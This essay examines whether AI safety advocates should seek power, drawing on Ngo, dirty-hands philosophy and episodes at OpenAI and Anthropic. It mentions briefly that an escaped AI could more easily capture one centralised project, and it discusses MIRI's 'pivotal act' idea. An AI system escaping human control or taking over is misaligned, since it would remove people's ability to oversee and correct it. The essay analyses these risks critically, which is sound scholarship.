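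Persuasion leaves people very free. A writer who convinces a million readers that AI is dangerous has a lot of influence, but any of them can change their mind. An official can bind people who disagree with her, although the law limits what she may order and somebody can usually remove her. A donor's power is harder to contest. He can't give orders, but researchers who depend on his grants learn what he likes to hear, and nobody can vote him out.

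Control over AI could leave other people with no freedom. If one company had a system far more capable than anyone else's, its chief executive might be able to disable rivals' computers or outmanoeuvre a government. People can also turn one sort of power into another. The founders of an AI company persuade investors to fund them, spend the money on computers, and end up controlling a technology, though nobody voted to give them that control.

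### Ngo on structural power-seeking

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. He did not accuse its members of selfishness, and he accepted that getting anything done requires some power. His examples include raising large sums, gaining influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, keeping research secret, and favouring people who already worry about AI for jobs and grants.

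Ngo thinks people in AI safety seek power more than most advocacy groups do. Many of them are consequentialists, and power is an obvious means to almost any result. They expect the rest of the world to act too late, so they feel everything depends on them. They have also recruited mainly from an elite with similar motives instead of the general public.

Outsiders can't see anyone's motives, and they know that people who want power usually offer a noble reason. So they look at who would gain power and resist on that basis. Ngo's examples of backlash against AI safety include criticism of billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism, and a movement for faster, open-source AI. He expects the struggle to get harder as more people realise how valuable control of AI is, because some of them will be extremely good at winning such struggles.

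He advises working on legitimacy, by informing the public and creating safeguards against anyone gaining too much power, and caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already fear AI. In a later addition, he warned against thinking it is your job to "ensure" that AI goes well. People who think this try to control anyone who might spoil their plan. Others then resist, so the planners become more worried and seek still more control. He would rather they made contributions that will help if the rest of the world cooperates.

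Ngo worked at OpenAI when he published this, and some readers pointed out that his employer was seeking far more power than any campaign group. He had already said that everyone expects companies to seek power. When another reader asked how he knew that AI safety was more power-seeking than, say, the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society, he admitted he wasn't sure. The comparison matters less than the resistance he describes, which any group will meet if it gains power quickly.

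A commenter raised a more serious objection to both pieces of advice. Competent officials and a respected movement would not help much, the commenter thought, and success would require something much closer to "our" people in power. But the commenter also distrusted unlimited power, especially when the people asking for it can't yet say what they will do with it. Ngo replied that people very easily overrate power, so a belief that nothing else will work probably comes from that bias.

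That is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't refute the commenter. A competent minister may know all the evidence and still accept a risk that the advocate considers insane, because voters want jobs and medicines soon. If the advocate follows Ngo's advice, she will sometimes lose to him. She has to decide whether she would accept losing, and whether she would want a rival with the opposite views to accept it if she won.

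Safety advocates can also do harm by succeeding. In his talk *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025), Ngo claimed that environmentalists had worsened climate change by blocking nuclear power. He worried that safety advocates might do something similar, for example by centralising power over AI in a way that makes an AI takeover easier. A system that escaped human control could presumably capture one all-powerful project more easily than twenty competing ones.

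### The argument for taking control

The argument for gathering power over AI has at least four premises:

1. Whoever controls the most advanced AI will largely decide how things turn out.
2. We would use that control better than the people who would otherwise have it.
3. We can win it.
4. Holding it will not change us for the worse.

None of these premises is absurd. Suppose, for illustration, that an advocate gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, where each number is the chance that a premise is true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all four are true is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.126, or about 13%. If she raises every number by 0.1, the result is only about 24%. She may not notice how weak the argument is, because she considers the premises one at a time and finds each plausible.

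A 13% chance of saving the world may not be worth taking, because failure would do harm. If her side can't win control, it has probably made the race faster and trained engineers who will work for the winner. If it wins and then uses its power badly, the world has a small group in charge whom nobody can remove, and who may still be sure of their own good intentions. If success is worth 10 units and failure does 1 unit of harm, the plan is worth (0.126 × 10) − (0.874 × 1) = 0.39. If failure does 2 units of harm, the plan is worth −0.49. The decision therefore depends at least as much on how bad failure would be as on the four probabilities.

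She could object that dividing any plan into steps can make it look hopeless. Safety through legislation needs the public to care, a government to act, other countries to follow and the rules to work. If each step has a probability of 0.5, the plan has about a 6% chance of success, which is worse than 13%. This is a fair point, so the multiplication doesn't refute the argument for power. A better objection is that a failed attempt to lead the race leaves behind a more powerful technology, whereas a failed campaign for a law usually leaves the world about where it was.

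### Companies founded for safety

People have tried this plan several times. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, so somebody other than Google should develop it first. Google owned DeepMind, whose co-founder Shane Legg had given talks about AI's dangers. Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit that December. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left it and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they distrusted OpenAI's approach to safety. Musk started xAI in 2023.

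Each group thought it would be more responsible than the people then in the lead. They can't all have been right, and every new company gave the existing ones another rival to stay ahead of. Sincere and well-informed people have asserted the second premise about themselves and denied it about one another, which is fairly strong evidence against taking it on trust.

OpenAI's founders argued about this in 2017. They had realised they would need billions of dollars to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people, and they were negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company. In emails published by OpenAI (2024), Musk proposed that he should "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but said this would change quickly as the board grew. On 20 September Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told him that the structure could give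 him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", although he had said he didn't want it. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship." Musk was worried that the head of DeepMind might create such a dictatorship, and they thought it would be a bad idea to build a structure that would let Musk create one.

Sutskever and Brockman also admitted their own failings. They had kept quiet about control because they feared losing Musk as a partner and were influenced by the prospect of money in two or three years. They had not thought through what success would mean because taking it seriously had seemed too "hubristic". They questioned Altman's motives too, asking why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI was connected to his political goals. Musk replied that discussions were over and that he would stop funding them if they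 were only using his donations to create a start-up.

OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, so the selection favours the company. But ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes the warning about absolute control from the court case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman told the jury that Musk had promised to give up control later but refused to sign a contract binding him to do so. Altman also testified that when co-founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk said that maybe he should pass it to his children. Altman has an obvious interest in telling this story, but a person who means to give up power has little reason to refuse a contract that requires it.

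In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground." He thought that to keep it, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and make clear that it would not destroy the world in a close race. Just over a year later OpenAI created a company that could pay investors a limited profit. It says that it saw no other way to raise the money and that the nonprofit stayed in charge. Both claims may be true, but outsiders had trusted OpenAI partly because it wasn't a business, and it lost some of that trust when it became one.

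Ngo's history of the field, *What just happened?*, describes how arguments for safety contributed to the technology's development. At OpenAI, Amodei argued that researchers needed stronger language models to have meaningful conversations with them about human values, and he led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips. Researchers who worried about alignment developed the method of training models on human ratings of their answers, which made chatbots pleasant to use. Others taught a model to look things up online so that it would be more honest, and ChatGPT inherited much of that work. Geoffrey Irving had by then left OpenAI for DeepMind, where he argued that language models deserved more attention and in 2020 helped start work on the company's first large one. Anthropic's first paper described a language assistant the company had built partly to have something to align.

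Ngo doesn't claim to know that all this made the world worse. He argues that people who regularly achieve the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power, and that the alignment community has therefore lost "any moral right to try to gain power on altruistic grounds". He doesn't object to its members having power if they are open about it and have enough integrity to hold it.

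Some readers disagreed. One suspected that improving AI was much easier than aligning it, and that any warning about AGI was bound to inspire some people to build it, so it isn't clear that advocates had a better option. Another said that many people Ngo wants to convince think it is good that Anthropic exists, because it does useful alignment research and would probably support a pause. These are reasonable replies to the charge of bad judgement, but they don't restore the third premise, because if attempts to lead the race predictably strengthen competitors, winning it is harder than the founders thought.

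A researcher who replied to *What just happened?* raised a different problem. In early 2023 the researcher's group had several ideas for making language models more capable, but decided not to publish them and worked on theory instead. Nobody gave the group credit for holding back, and it had trouble keeping staff and raising money. If this is typical, people who hold back lose influence, and most of those who reach the top are people who did not hold back.

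Anthropic's defence is the bet described earlier, that careful developers should be among the leaders if powerful AI is coming anyway. Ngo credits the company with not releasing its chatbot before ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It hoped competitors would adopt similar rules and governments would make them compulsory.

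In February 2026 Anthropic revised the policy and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what others did. Under the new version, Anthropic relies more on publishing its safety plans and regular risk reports, one of which METR later reviewed. The policy leaves room for a delay if the company believes both that it is leading the race and that the danger of catastrophe is serious. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead.

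This is consistent with the original bet, and Anthropic announced the change openly. A pause by one company might well have let a less careful one take the lead. But the promise was meant for times when it would be hard to keep, and the company gave it up before having to keep it. This counts against the fourth premise even if nobody at Anthropic became greedy. Leading developers come to believe that the world needs them to stay ahead, and that belief weakens every limit that would slow them down. Anthropic has kept some limits, such as those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Ngo counts the company's stand against the Trump administration, to some extent, among the field's few good examples of standing up to powerful people.

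### The pivotal act

The most extreme version of the plan is the pivotal act. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used this term for a decisive step, taken with an advanced AI's help, that stops anyone else from building a more dangerous one. Their usual example was melting all the world's graphics chips, which AI systems run on. Yudkowsky said that this example wouldn't work and that he used it only to illustrate how drastic a real pivotal act would have to be.

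Supporters point out that such a group need not govern anybody. It could enforce one rule, a ban on building dangerous AI, and leave everything else to governments. They add that proposing an act for a government to carry out is very different from planning to do it yourself. But a commenter on Ngo's essay wrote that a private attempt would start with something like terrorism and might soon turn into an insurrection, because governments would try to seize the AI. A group that could defeat every government over one rule could also defeat them over any other, and everyone else would have to rely on its promise not to.

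The mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), objected that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A team that intends to shut down every other project by force has to recruit people who can tolerate hostility to the rest of the world, and other institutions will not want to cooperate with it. As the team grows, its members will begin to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. If the team gets a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before its rivals can defend themselves, and may act rashly. Critch thought that legitimate institutions should stop dangerous projects, and that the need for a decisive change doesn't mean one group must bring it about alone.

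His objection is strongest while other routes remain open. If a team had a safe and decisive AI, and knew that a rival would release a lethal one next week, arguments about recruitment would come too late. But the team would need to be right about its own system, the rival's system and the effects of acting, and it would have to decide within days, probably in secret. The unilateralist's curse applies strongly here, because several teams might each conclude that their own AI is safe and a rival's is lethal.

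### What an office permits

Unlike such a team, Walzer's politician was elected, can be removed, and is responsible for the people in the apartment buildings because they are his citizens. Whether a person without an office may claim the same permission depends on why the office matters.

Nagel's *Ruthlessness in Public Life* (1978) begins with the way public roles seem to protect people from blame. Robert McNamara, secretary of defence during the Vietnam War, was by then president of the World Bank, and Nagel thought few people who had protested against the war would feel more than mildly uncomfortable about meeting him. Nagel considers much of this protection an illusion. Joining the army can't give someone a duty to obey every order, just as signing a contract with the Mafia can't give them a duty to kill indebted gamblers.

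Even so, Nagel thinks that public morality differs from private morality. We care both about what will happen and about what we ourselves are doing. Private people must mostly avoid harming others and may otherwise live as they like. Public institutions have no private lives and serve large numbers of people, so they should give more weight to results and be more impartial. For instance, a tax office may take part of a rich man's income to pay for a hospital, but a neighbour who did so would be stealing. Nagel thinks that how much ruthlessness we can accept depends on the moral features of the institution.

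In a footnote he extends much of this, to some degree, to charities, political parties and revolutionary movements. AI safety advocates could therefore use the argument, but they would have to show that their institution has the right features. An AI company whose staff and investors grow rich when it moves fast will struggle to show that it is impartial. A charitable foundation may find that easier, though nobody can outvote its donor.

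The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dirty hands raises a difficulty for anyone who justifies an act by appealing to their role. In an emergency, general morality normally overrides the special duties of a job. For example, a counsellor at the University of California learned that a client planned to kill a young woman called Tarasoff. He broke confidentiality to tell the police, but nobody warned her, and the client killed her. A court later held that he should have warned her or her family too. A leader who claims that his role allows him to torture wants the duties of the job to override general morality instead. So does an executive who says that his position requires him to gamble with other people's lives.

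Dennis Thompson argues in *Political Ethics and Public Office* (1987) that democratic leaders act with the citizens' consent, "not only in our name but on our principles". If he is right, citizens share responsibility for their leaders' dirty acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry questions whether an election authorises so much. Hiring a debt collector doesn't authorise him to torture debtors, even if nothing else would make them pay. Citizens also disagree about what their leaders may do, and many dirty acts break the law or the promises on which a leader won office.

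These objections show that an election doesn't permit everything, but Thompson's argument still explains what an election adds. According to *Personal Responsibility* (1988), a review essay on his book, the classic way to keep officials honest combines democratic sovereignty with hierarchical accountability. Officials answer to their superiors, who ultimately answer to the people. An engineer at an AI company also answers to a superior, but the chain ends with directors and investors. If the company does something terrible for humanity's sake, humanity has not consented and doesn't share the guilt.

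Hall (2026), in *Seductions of Power*, argues that telling elected leaders they must sometimes commit grave wrongs is likely to make them less responsible, because a responsible leader will strongly resist such advice. He quotes Judith Shklar's remark that necessity is the usual excuse for the worst public acts. If Hall is right to worry about elected leaders, we should worry more about people whom voters can't remove.

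### Domination by people who mean well

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit gives a different reason to care about authority. He argues that freedom requires more than being left alone. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases for years, but he is still unfree because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit calls this domination, which is the power to interfere in someone's choices arbitrarily, without being forced to take account of that person's interests and opinions. A judge who can send people to prison doesn't dominate them if the law, appeals and public scrutiny control what she does.

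On this view, a company that could overrule every government would dominate everyone, even if its founders were morally perfect and never used the power. The second and fourth premises of the argument for taking control, that we would use power well and that we would stay good, don't answer this objection, because they only promise that whoever dominates will be benevolent.

Matthew Kramer objects that the mere ability to interfere matters less to freedom than Pettit thinks. He imagines a gentle giant who could subdue a whole community but prefers to live alone in the hills. The giant's neighbours lose very little freedom, because he is so unlikely to interfere. This seems right if they know what he is like. But nobody can examine a company's future leaders, and the emails of 2017 show that even close colleagues couldn't tell what one another would do with AGI. The neighbours would be sensible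 to ask for something stronger than the giant's good character, such as a restraint that they control.

Pettit's account also limits what an advocate may ask of governments. A law that let a few safety experts decide in secret which models are legal would create a new arbitrary power. To avoid this, the law would have to make the experts publish their reasons, give companies a right of appeal, and allow legislators to replace the experts.

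### Acting without a mandate

A mandate is authority to act for other people, given by them or by a procedure they accept. Advocates don't need a mandate for most of what they do. Anyone may publish a warning, refuse a job, organise a march or give money to people who argue for a law, because everyone else can still say no. Advocates do need a mandate when they bind others or expose them to serious danger without asking. By this standard, the companies that build the most powerful models need a mandate more than their critics do, and Carlsmith concedes this when he says no private company should be able to impose such a risk.

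Emergencies seem to justify acting without permission, but under conditions that someone who takes control of a decisive technology can't count on. A passer-by who sees smoke may break down a stranger's door, but she can show the neighbours the fire, she hands over to the fire brigade when it arrives, and she pays for the door if she was wrong. With the technology, the danger is still in the future and can't be shown to others, there may be nobody strong enough to take over from the person in control, and no one could make that person pay for the damage if they were wrong.

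The best reply for unelected advocates is that most of the people at risk have no vote anyway. Future people can't vote, and extinction would prevent them from existing. A farmer in Kenya can't vote for the American president, although American companies may be risking her life. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so it isn't obvious why someone who cares about everyone AI endangers should defer to the government Americans elect.

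This shows that a national election isn't enough, but not that an advocate may appoint herself instead. Neither the farmer nor the unborn have chosen her, and anyone can claim to speak for them. The head of an AI company can say that future people would want the cures he is working on, and that nobody has a right to slow him down. Children can't choose their guardians, but a court can appoint a guardian, require her to explain her decisions, and replace her. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, who can publish reviews and advise public bodies but can't overrule them. Advocates who take seriously the people who have no say have reason to build similar institutions for AI, with foreign governments taking part.

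The appeal to future people also supports using power to prevent an irreversible disaster more than using it to decide what values a superintelligence should have. Preventing a disaster leaves later generations able to make their own choices, but deciding those values takes a choice away from them, however generous the values are.

### The board that fired Altman

OpenAI's board had a mandate of sorts in November 2023. It controlled the company through the nonprofit, whose stated duty was to humanity, not investors, and it could legally dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November, four of its six members did so. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples.

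Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, learned of Altman's dismissal only shortly before the announcement. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who now regretted voting for the dismissal. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

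Helen Toner, one of those directors, explained the decision the following May. She said the board had learned from Twitter about ChatGPT's release, that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that executives had complained about how he treated people. A law firm's review for the new board had concluded in March that the directors acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety.

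The directors didn't have dirty hands by the four-part test, because dismissing a chief executive breaks no serious moral constraint. They also had good reasons to prepare in secret. Toner said they were sure that Altman would do everything he could to stop them if he found out. But that doesn't explain why they kept quiet after the vote, when they were asking employees, investors and the public to accept a drastic decision on trust while Altman's supporters gave interviews and organised a petition. They may have stayed quiet to protect the people who had complained, or on legal advice. They could still have said that he had misled them about safety processes, if they believed that.

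Explaining themselves earlier might not have saved the directors, since the employees had money at stake and many were loyal to Altman. But the board's only real source of strength was its claim to act for humanity, and humanity had no way to judge whether it did. Ngo includes the board, to some extent, among his examples of people who stood up to the powerful, which is fair as praise for courage. But the directors' duty to the whole world also gave them a duty to explain themselves to it, and they neglected this until it no longer made any difference.

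OpenAI's later restructuring gave elected officials a larger role in supervising it. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions in return for letting the company become a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The most important concession requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when making decisions about safety and security. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the attorneys general may meet the nonprofit's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year, and OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of changes that might weaken their oversight.

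This comes closer to what Pettit asks for, because officials voters can remove now have a right to question the company, but it has obvious gaps. As a commenter on Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* noted, the nonprofit's board can replace the company's directors at any time, but the two boards have been nearly identical, and Altman sits on both. The attorneys general answer only to voters in California and Delaware, who make up about half a percent of the people OpenAI's mission is supposed to benefit.

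## Character: what kind of person such roles need

Attorneys general can question OpenAI's directors a few times a year, but the directors make most of their decisions with no outsider watching. Most people in AI safety also make most of their decisions this way, so a lot depends on their character. Weber, Machiavelli and Williams each described the kind of person who should hold power, and they disagree about how much that person's conscience should restrain them.

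### Passion, responsibility and proportion

Weber asks what kind of person may "put his hand on the wheel of history", and names three qualities. The first is passion, meaning devotion to a cause. He distinguishes it from what the sociologist Georg Simmel called "sterile excitation", the thrill some intellectuals get from dramatic times. The second is responsibility, meaning that the needs of the cause guide what one does. The third is a sense of proportion, the ability to take in facts calmly and keep some distance from people, events and oneself. Weber thinks the hard part is combining passion with cool judgement in one person.

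Someone who believes she is helping to save humanity will seldom lack passion. The belief can sustain her through years of dull work on things like the rules for reporting AI accidents. Weber had such work in mind when he called politics "a strong and slow boring of hard boards". But the belief can also give her the excitement without the work. She may spend her time following rumours about the next model and arguing about how many years are left instead of finishing the rules.

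An advocate who believes everyone's life is at stake has good reason to check her facts twice and find out whether her work is helping. She may also start to feel responsible for everything, and treat a colleague who disagrees as an obstacle to saving the world.

An advocate's sense of proportion is probably at greatest risk, because almost anything looks small beside eight billion deaths. If she compares every broken promise with extinction, rather than with the little that breaking it would achieve, she will soon be unable to tell a small wrong from a large one.

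### The politician's deadly enemy

Weber says a politician must overcome vanity "daily and hourly", and defines vanity as the need to stand in the foreground as clearly as possible. He considers it an occupational disease among scholars, but a fairly harmless one, because a vain scholar can still do good research. Politicians have to seek power, and Weber thinks wanting it is normal. They go wrong when the pursuit of power stops serving the cause and becomes "purely personal self-intoxication".

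Vanity tempts politicians into what Max Weber calls the two deadly sins of politics, lack of objectivity and irresponsibility. A politician who lacks objectivity chases the glamorous appearance of power instead of real power. An irresponsible politician enjoys power for its own sake, without any purpose. Politicians who depend on their effect on an audience are especially at risk, because they can become actors who care mainly about the impression they make.

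Weber noticed that even people in modest posts can enjoy the feeling of having history in their hands. A junior researcher at an AI company may feel it as strongly as a minister does. Suppose she can either join a government advisory council, which meets twice a year and puts her photograph on its website, or help write, without credit, the test procedures that inspectors will use. The council seat might be the better choice, since a well-known researcher can get a hearing that an unknown one can't, but a vain person would give herself the same reason for taking it.

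She could check by imagining that a rival does the same work equally well and gets all the credit. Some disappointment would be natural, and Weber doubts anyone is entirely free from vanity. But if she would rather the work went undone, she is no longer serving the cause.

### The prince, the reluctant politician and tragic remorse

Machiavelli's prince learns how not to be good, because a ruler who is always good will lose to people who aren't. According to Nick and de Wijze, the political theorist Demetris Tillyris develops this idea by arguing that politics is always dirty, not only in rare emergencies. Leaders therefore can't expect to do one wrong, atone for it and become innocent again. They need what Machiavelli called *virtù*, the qualities that keep a political community alive and successful, some of which would be vices elsewhere. On this view, power should go to someone used to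 doing wrong, and communities that choose more scrupulous leaders will suffer for it.

William Galston has a milder version, in which politicians need a toughness between squeamishness and callousness. Elizabeth Wolgast rejects the whole idea, arguing that if democratic politics requires any virtues, they are those of a good citizen and a good person.

Williams agrees with Machiavelli that politicians must sometimes do disagreeable things, but he wants politicians who dislike doing them. He thinks that only those who are reluctant when such an act is necessary have much chance of avoiding it when it isn't. One reason is that nobody has a talent for judging every case correctly. Good judgement depends on habits of feeling and, in a group, on which objections people can raise without embarrassment. Reluctance is "an essential obstacle against the happy acceptance of the intolerable." The other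 reason is that reluctance is the correct response even to a necessary act, because the act still wrongs somebody. Williams does not ask politicians to display their unhappiness, which is worth little if they are as ruthless as everyone else.

Williams recalls a politician who used to dismiss moral objections as "not a serious political argument", though Williams thought this was partly bluff. Something similar could easily happen at an AI safety organisation. If the director answers a moral objection by saying that everyone might die, the person who raised it will probably keep quiet next time. On Williams's account, such a group will commit unnecessary wrongs.

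The third portrait is mainly of someone who has already done wrong. In *Tragic-Remorse*, de Wijze (2005) distinguishes tragic remorse from regret and ordinary remorse. Someone who feels ordinary remorse thinks she is morally defective, whereas someone who feels tragic remorse feels that a justified act has violated and dirtied her. Tragic remorse should also move her to explain herself to the people affected and repair what she can. In her doctoral thesis, Nick (2019) argues that tragic remorse helps people understand what morality requires of them in such a situation. This suggests giving power to people who have gone back to those they wronged.

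De Wijze thinks dirty-hands situations arise because of other people's evil acts or projects. The head of an AI company might find this view convenient, because it lets him say that his rivals' recklessness forced him to take risks. But he is in the race too, and his rivals can say the same about him.

Tillyris argues in *Dirty Hands and Suffering* that a good politician need not suffer at all for what he has done and may accept it calmly. This is partly right. A leader who calmly compensates his victims is better than one who suffers but does nothing for them. But, as Williams feared, a leader who feels calm about one wrong may find the next one easier to commit.

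Suppose the director of a campaign group gets hold of a colleague's private emails, which would embarrass the sponsor of a weak AI bill. The prince would publish them immediately. Williams's politician would hate the idea, look for another way to defeat the bill, and probably find enough flaws in its text. De Wijze's agent might publish them if nothing else would work, but she would then tell her colleague what she had done and try to make it up to him. Williams's portrait is the most useful for choosing leaders, because people can see whether a candidate hesitates over small wrongs before they trust her with anything larger.

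### Hall's case against the theory

All three portraits assume that good leaders will sometimes have to do wrong. Hall thinks responsible leaders should resist this idea and responsible citizens should distrust it. He begins by asking whom the theory of dirty hands is for, a question he takes from Williams. Machiavelli wrote *The Prince* as if to a ruler but meant to teach a much wider public about politics. The theory of dirty hands could be meant for leaders, the citizens who judge them, or both.

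Hall calls the theory of dirty hands seductive because it makes the politician who orders torture to save the city a kind of martyr, who ruins himself for everyone else's sake. But a leader who understands Weber's warning about vanity knows that tragic decisions can bring glory, and that the prospect of glory may distort her judgement. Leaders who mean well can also misjudge what is necessary. Hall quotes the writer Ariel Dorfman, who observed that torturers usually think of themselves as guardians of the common good. Most of these sincere people were wrong, unless most torture really was necessary.

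She should be equally suspicious of her advisers when they plead necessity. The political theorist Judith Shklar asked how genuine such necessities are. She admired Montaigne and Montesquieu, who accepted that states have urgent needs but knew that much of what rulers called necessity was "merely princely wilfulness". Officials who want permission to torture a prisoner always say that this time it really is necessary. Hall shares Shue's doubts about the usual story of the hidden bomb, and calls it "cartoonish" because it assumes that torture will work. Politicians still use it. Boris Johnson and Theresa May both brought it up when discussing torture and other cruel treatment with a parliamentary committee.

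Hall also objects to letting a leader make such decisions by privately weighing means and ends. Democracies have built public institutions partly to protect people from one person's bad judgement, and a leader who bypasses those institutions needs to be far surer of the results than she usually can be.

Hall thinks citizens should be wary of people in power without becoming so cynical that they deny politics can do any good. Politicians would prefer a more trusting public, so they gain if citizens come to believe that admirable leaders must sometimes do terrible things. Someone might defend the theory as a way to help citizens decide afterwards whether a wrong was justified, but Hall replies that governments rarely give them the information they would need. He agrees that governments should be more open, but he doesn't think anyone needed the theory to learn that.

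### A refutation or a warning?

Hall says he is not refuting the theory. He accepts that torture might in some case be both right and wrong, even if nobody should trust a leader who thinks she is facing such a case. He also distinguishes his argument from the view that philosophers should keep dangerous theories to themselves. Yet he concludes that people who want responsible politics should perhaps largely stop thinking in these terms, which is close to advising against teaching the theory.

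Arithmetic supports his caution. Suppose that only five in 100 claims of necessity are genuine, and that a leader judges both kinds correctly 90% of the time. On average, she will accept 4.5 of the five genuine claims and 9.5 of the 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of the wrongs she commits will be needless. If vanity lowers her accuracy to 70%, she will accept 3.5 genuine claims and 28.5 false ones, and almost nine in ten of her wrongs will be needless. These numbers are invented, but even a good judge will commit many needless wrongs if false claims are much more common than genuine ones.

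But a leader who rejects all hundred claims lets five disasters happen. If a disaster is bad enough, she should accept some needless wrongs to prevent it, and an AI safety advocate will say that extinction is bad enough. Williams warned about this kind of reasoning. Political prizes are, or seem, so large that violating someone's rights can appear justified "for the sake of an outside chance" of winning them.

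Walzer would agree with much of this. In a later essay that Nick and de Wijze quote, he says that a strong leader refuses to kill the innocent "again and again, until the heavens are about to fall". This is very close to the resistance Hall recommends. The remaining danger is that readers will remember the hidden bomb and forget the refusals. That is a better reason to teach the theory with real cases than to stop teaching it. One such case is that of Daschner, the Frankfurt deputy police chief who ordered a threat of torture to save a boy who was already dead.

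Hall limits his argument to grave violence and leaves open whether it applies to shabby deals. In AI safety it therefore applies most clearly to sabotage, or to a group that plans to shut down its rivals by force. It applies less to a bargain over a bill, which opponents can read and criticise. But people can see themselves as martyrs without hurting anyone. An employee might say that her company could kill everyone, and that she works there because somebody careful has to. She may be right, but if she sees the job as a sacrifice, she should also notice that it gives her a high salary and fascinating work.

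### How people reason in their own favour

Hall treats self-deception as common knowledge and cites no experiments, but a well-known one supports him. In a study published in 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues asked pairs of students to play the two sides in a lawsuit over a road accident. Everyone read the same case file, and each pair then tried to agree on a settlement, with real money at stake. When the students learned their side before reading the file, 28% of the pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards.

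This is probably because students who already knew their side read the evidence in their own favour. None of them had power over other people, so the experiment can't show whether power makes the bias worse. But it suggests an advocate should write down what she thinks of an AI company before she applies for a job there, because she may read the same evidence differently once she is an employee.

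People who seek influence to reduce the risk from AI can also lose sight of that aim. Advocates describe several ways this could happen. In one, a person still cares about the risk but never gets round to acting on it. There is always another promotion to win first, and she can't be sure the critical time has come until it is over.

An adviser's commitment to preventing extinction can also weaken in small steps. Suppose she cares 5% less about it each time she moves to a more influential post, because her new colleagues talk about jobs and competition with China. Each change seems acceptable to her because she judges it by the values she holds by then. After ten moves she cares about 60% as much as she did at first (0.95^10), and after twenty about 36%, a loss she would never have agreed to all at once. Organisations can change in the same way. A policy institute hires people for their contacts,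 the new staff alter its priorities slightly, and some of its most committed researchers leave, which speeds up the change.

A third way involves status. Among people who worry about AI, she earns respect by working on the risk, so wanting respect does little harm. In a ministry or a large company, people may instead admire a successful product or a quick response to the latest scandal. If she still seeks respect there, she will end up working on those things, perhaps without deciding to.

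A change of priorities may also mean that she has learned something. To tell the difference, she could write down what she will use her influence for and by what date, and give the note to a friend in another line of work who will ask about it.

### Different offices need different virtues

The literature on dirty hands mostly concerns presidents and generals. In *Ruling Passions*, Sabl (2002) thinks this makes everyday politics look worse than it is. He writes that in a stable democracy most political hands are "sweaty with handshakes, not dirty with clear moral filth". He counts activists and community organisers as holders of political office, although nobody elected them, and judges them by whether they make democracy better or worse.

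Sabl argues that different offices need different virtues, and gives a good and a bad example for each office. A senator should resist unwise public passions while taking seriously the fears behind them. His good example is Everett Dirksen and his bad one is Joseph McCarthy. A moral activist should appeal to values the public already shares, as Martin Luther King did. Sabl contrasts King with Frances Willard, whose campaign to prohibit alcohol, he thinks, damaged liberty. An organiser should help people with little power to pursue their own interests. Sabl admires the civil rights organiser Ella Baker and criticises Stokely Carmichael, whose hatred, Sabl believes, made him confuse self-promotion with progress.

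Sabl derives all this from a theory of "democratic constancy", the steady pursuit of long-term interests. Fishkin (2004), reviewing the book, found the connection between the theory and such specific advice far from clear. The criticism is fair, but the idea that different offices need different virtues is plausible without the theory. Sabl does not discuss AI, but we can extend his approach to it by asking what each role tempts people to do.

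An insider needs independence, because the company pays her and probably employs many of her friends. Her likely vice is loyalty that she mistakes for patience. Williams remarks that the argument for "working from within" has kept many queasy people tied to appalling ventures for remarkably long periods. Her motives are hard to judge, because resigning would change her whole career, and even an honest person has to take that into account. The limits she set herself are easier to examine. Carlsmith, for example, wrote down what would make him leave Anthropic. An insider who rewrites such a condition once it is met has failed.

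An adviser needs candour, which Soares would call courage. She is likely to be too eager to please, because ministers tend to stop consulting people who give unwelcome advice. Williams repeats a remark attributed to the economist John Maynard Keynes, about an American official with his ear so close to the ground that he could not hear an upright man. If an adviser's memos over five years never recommended anything the minister disliked, she has probably been fitting her advice to his views.

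A donor needs restraint. The people who know enough to correct him often want his money, and his likely vice is taking their agreement as proof that he is right. It is a bad sign if no one he funds has ever publicly contradicted him and then had their grant renewed. He could protect himself by giving a serious critic ten years of funding that he cannot withdraw.

Self-command is the virtue a protester most needs, because anger helps bring people onto the street and can easily become their reason for staying. Sabl describes a bad organiser who pursues hatred for its own sake and soon abandons the interests of the people he claims to help. A protest leader may be heading that way if he is disappointed when a company grants one of the group's demands, or if he denounces an offer before reading it. He can still reject an offer as inadequate, especially if the group said beforehand what would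 be enough.

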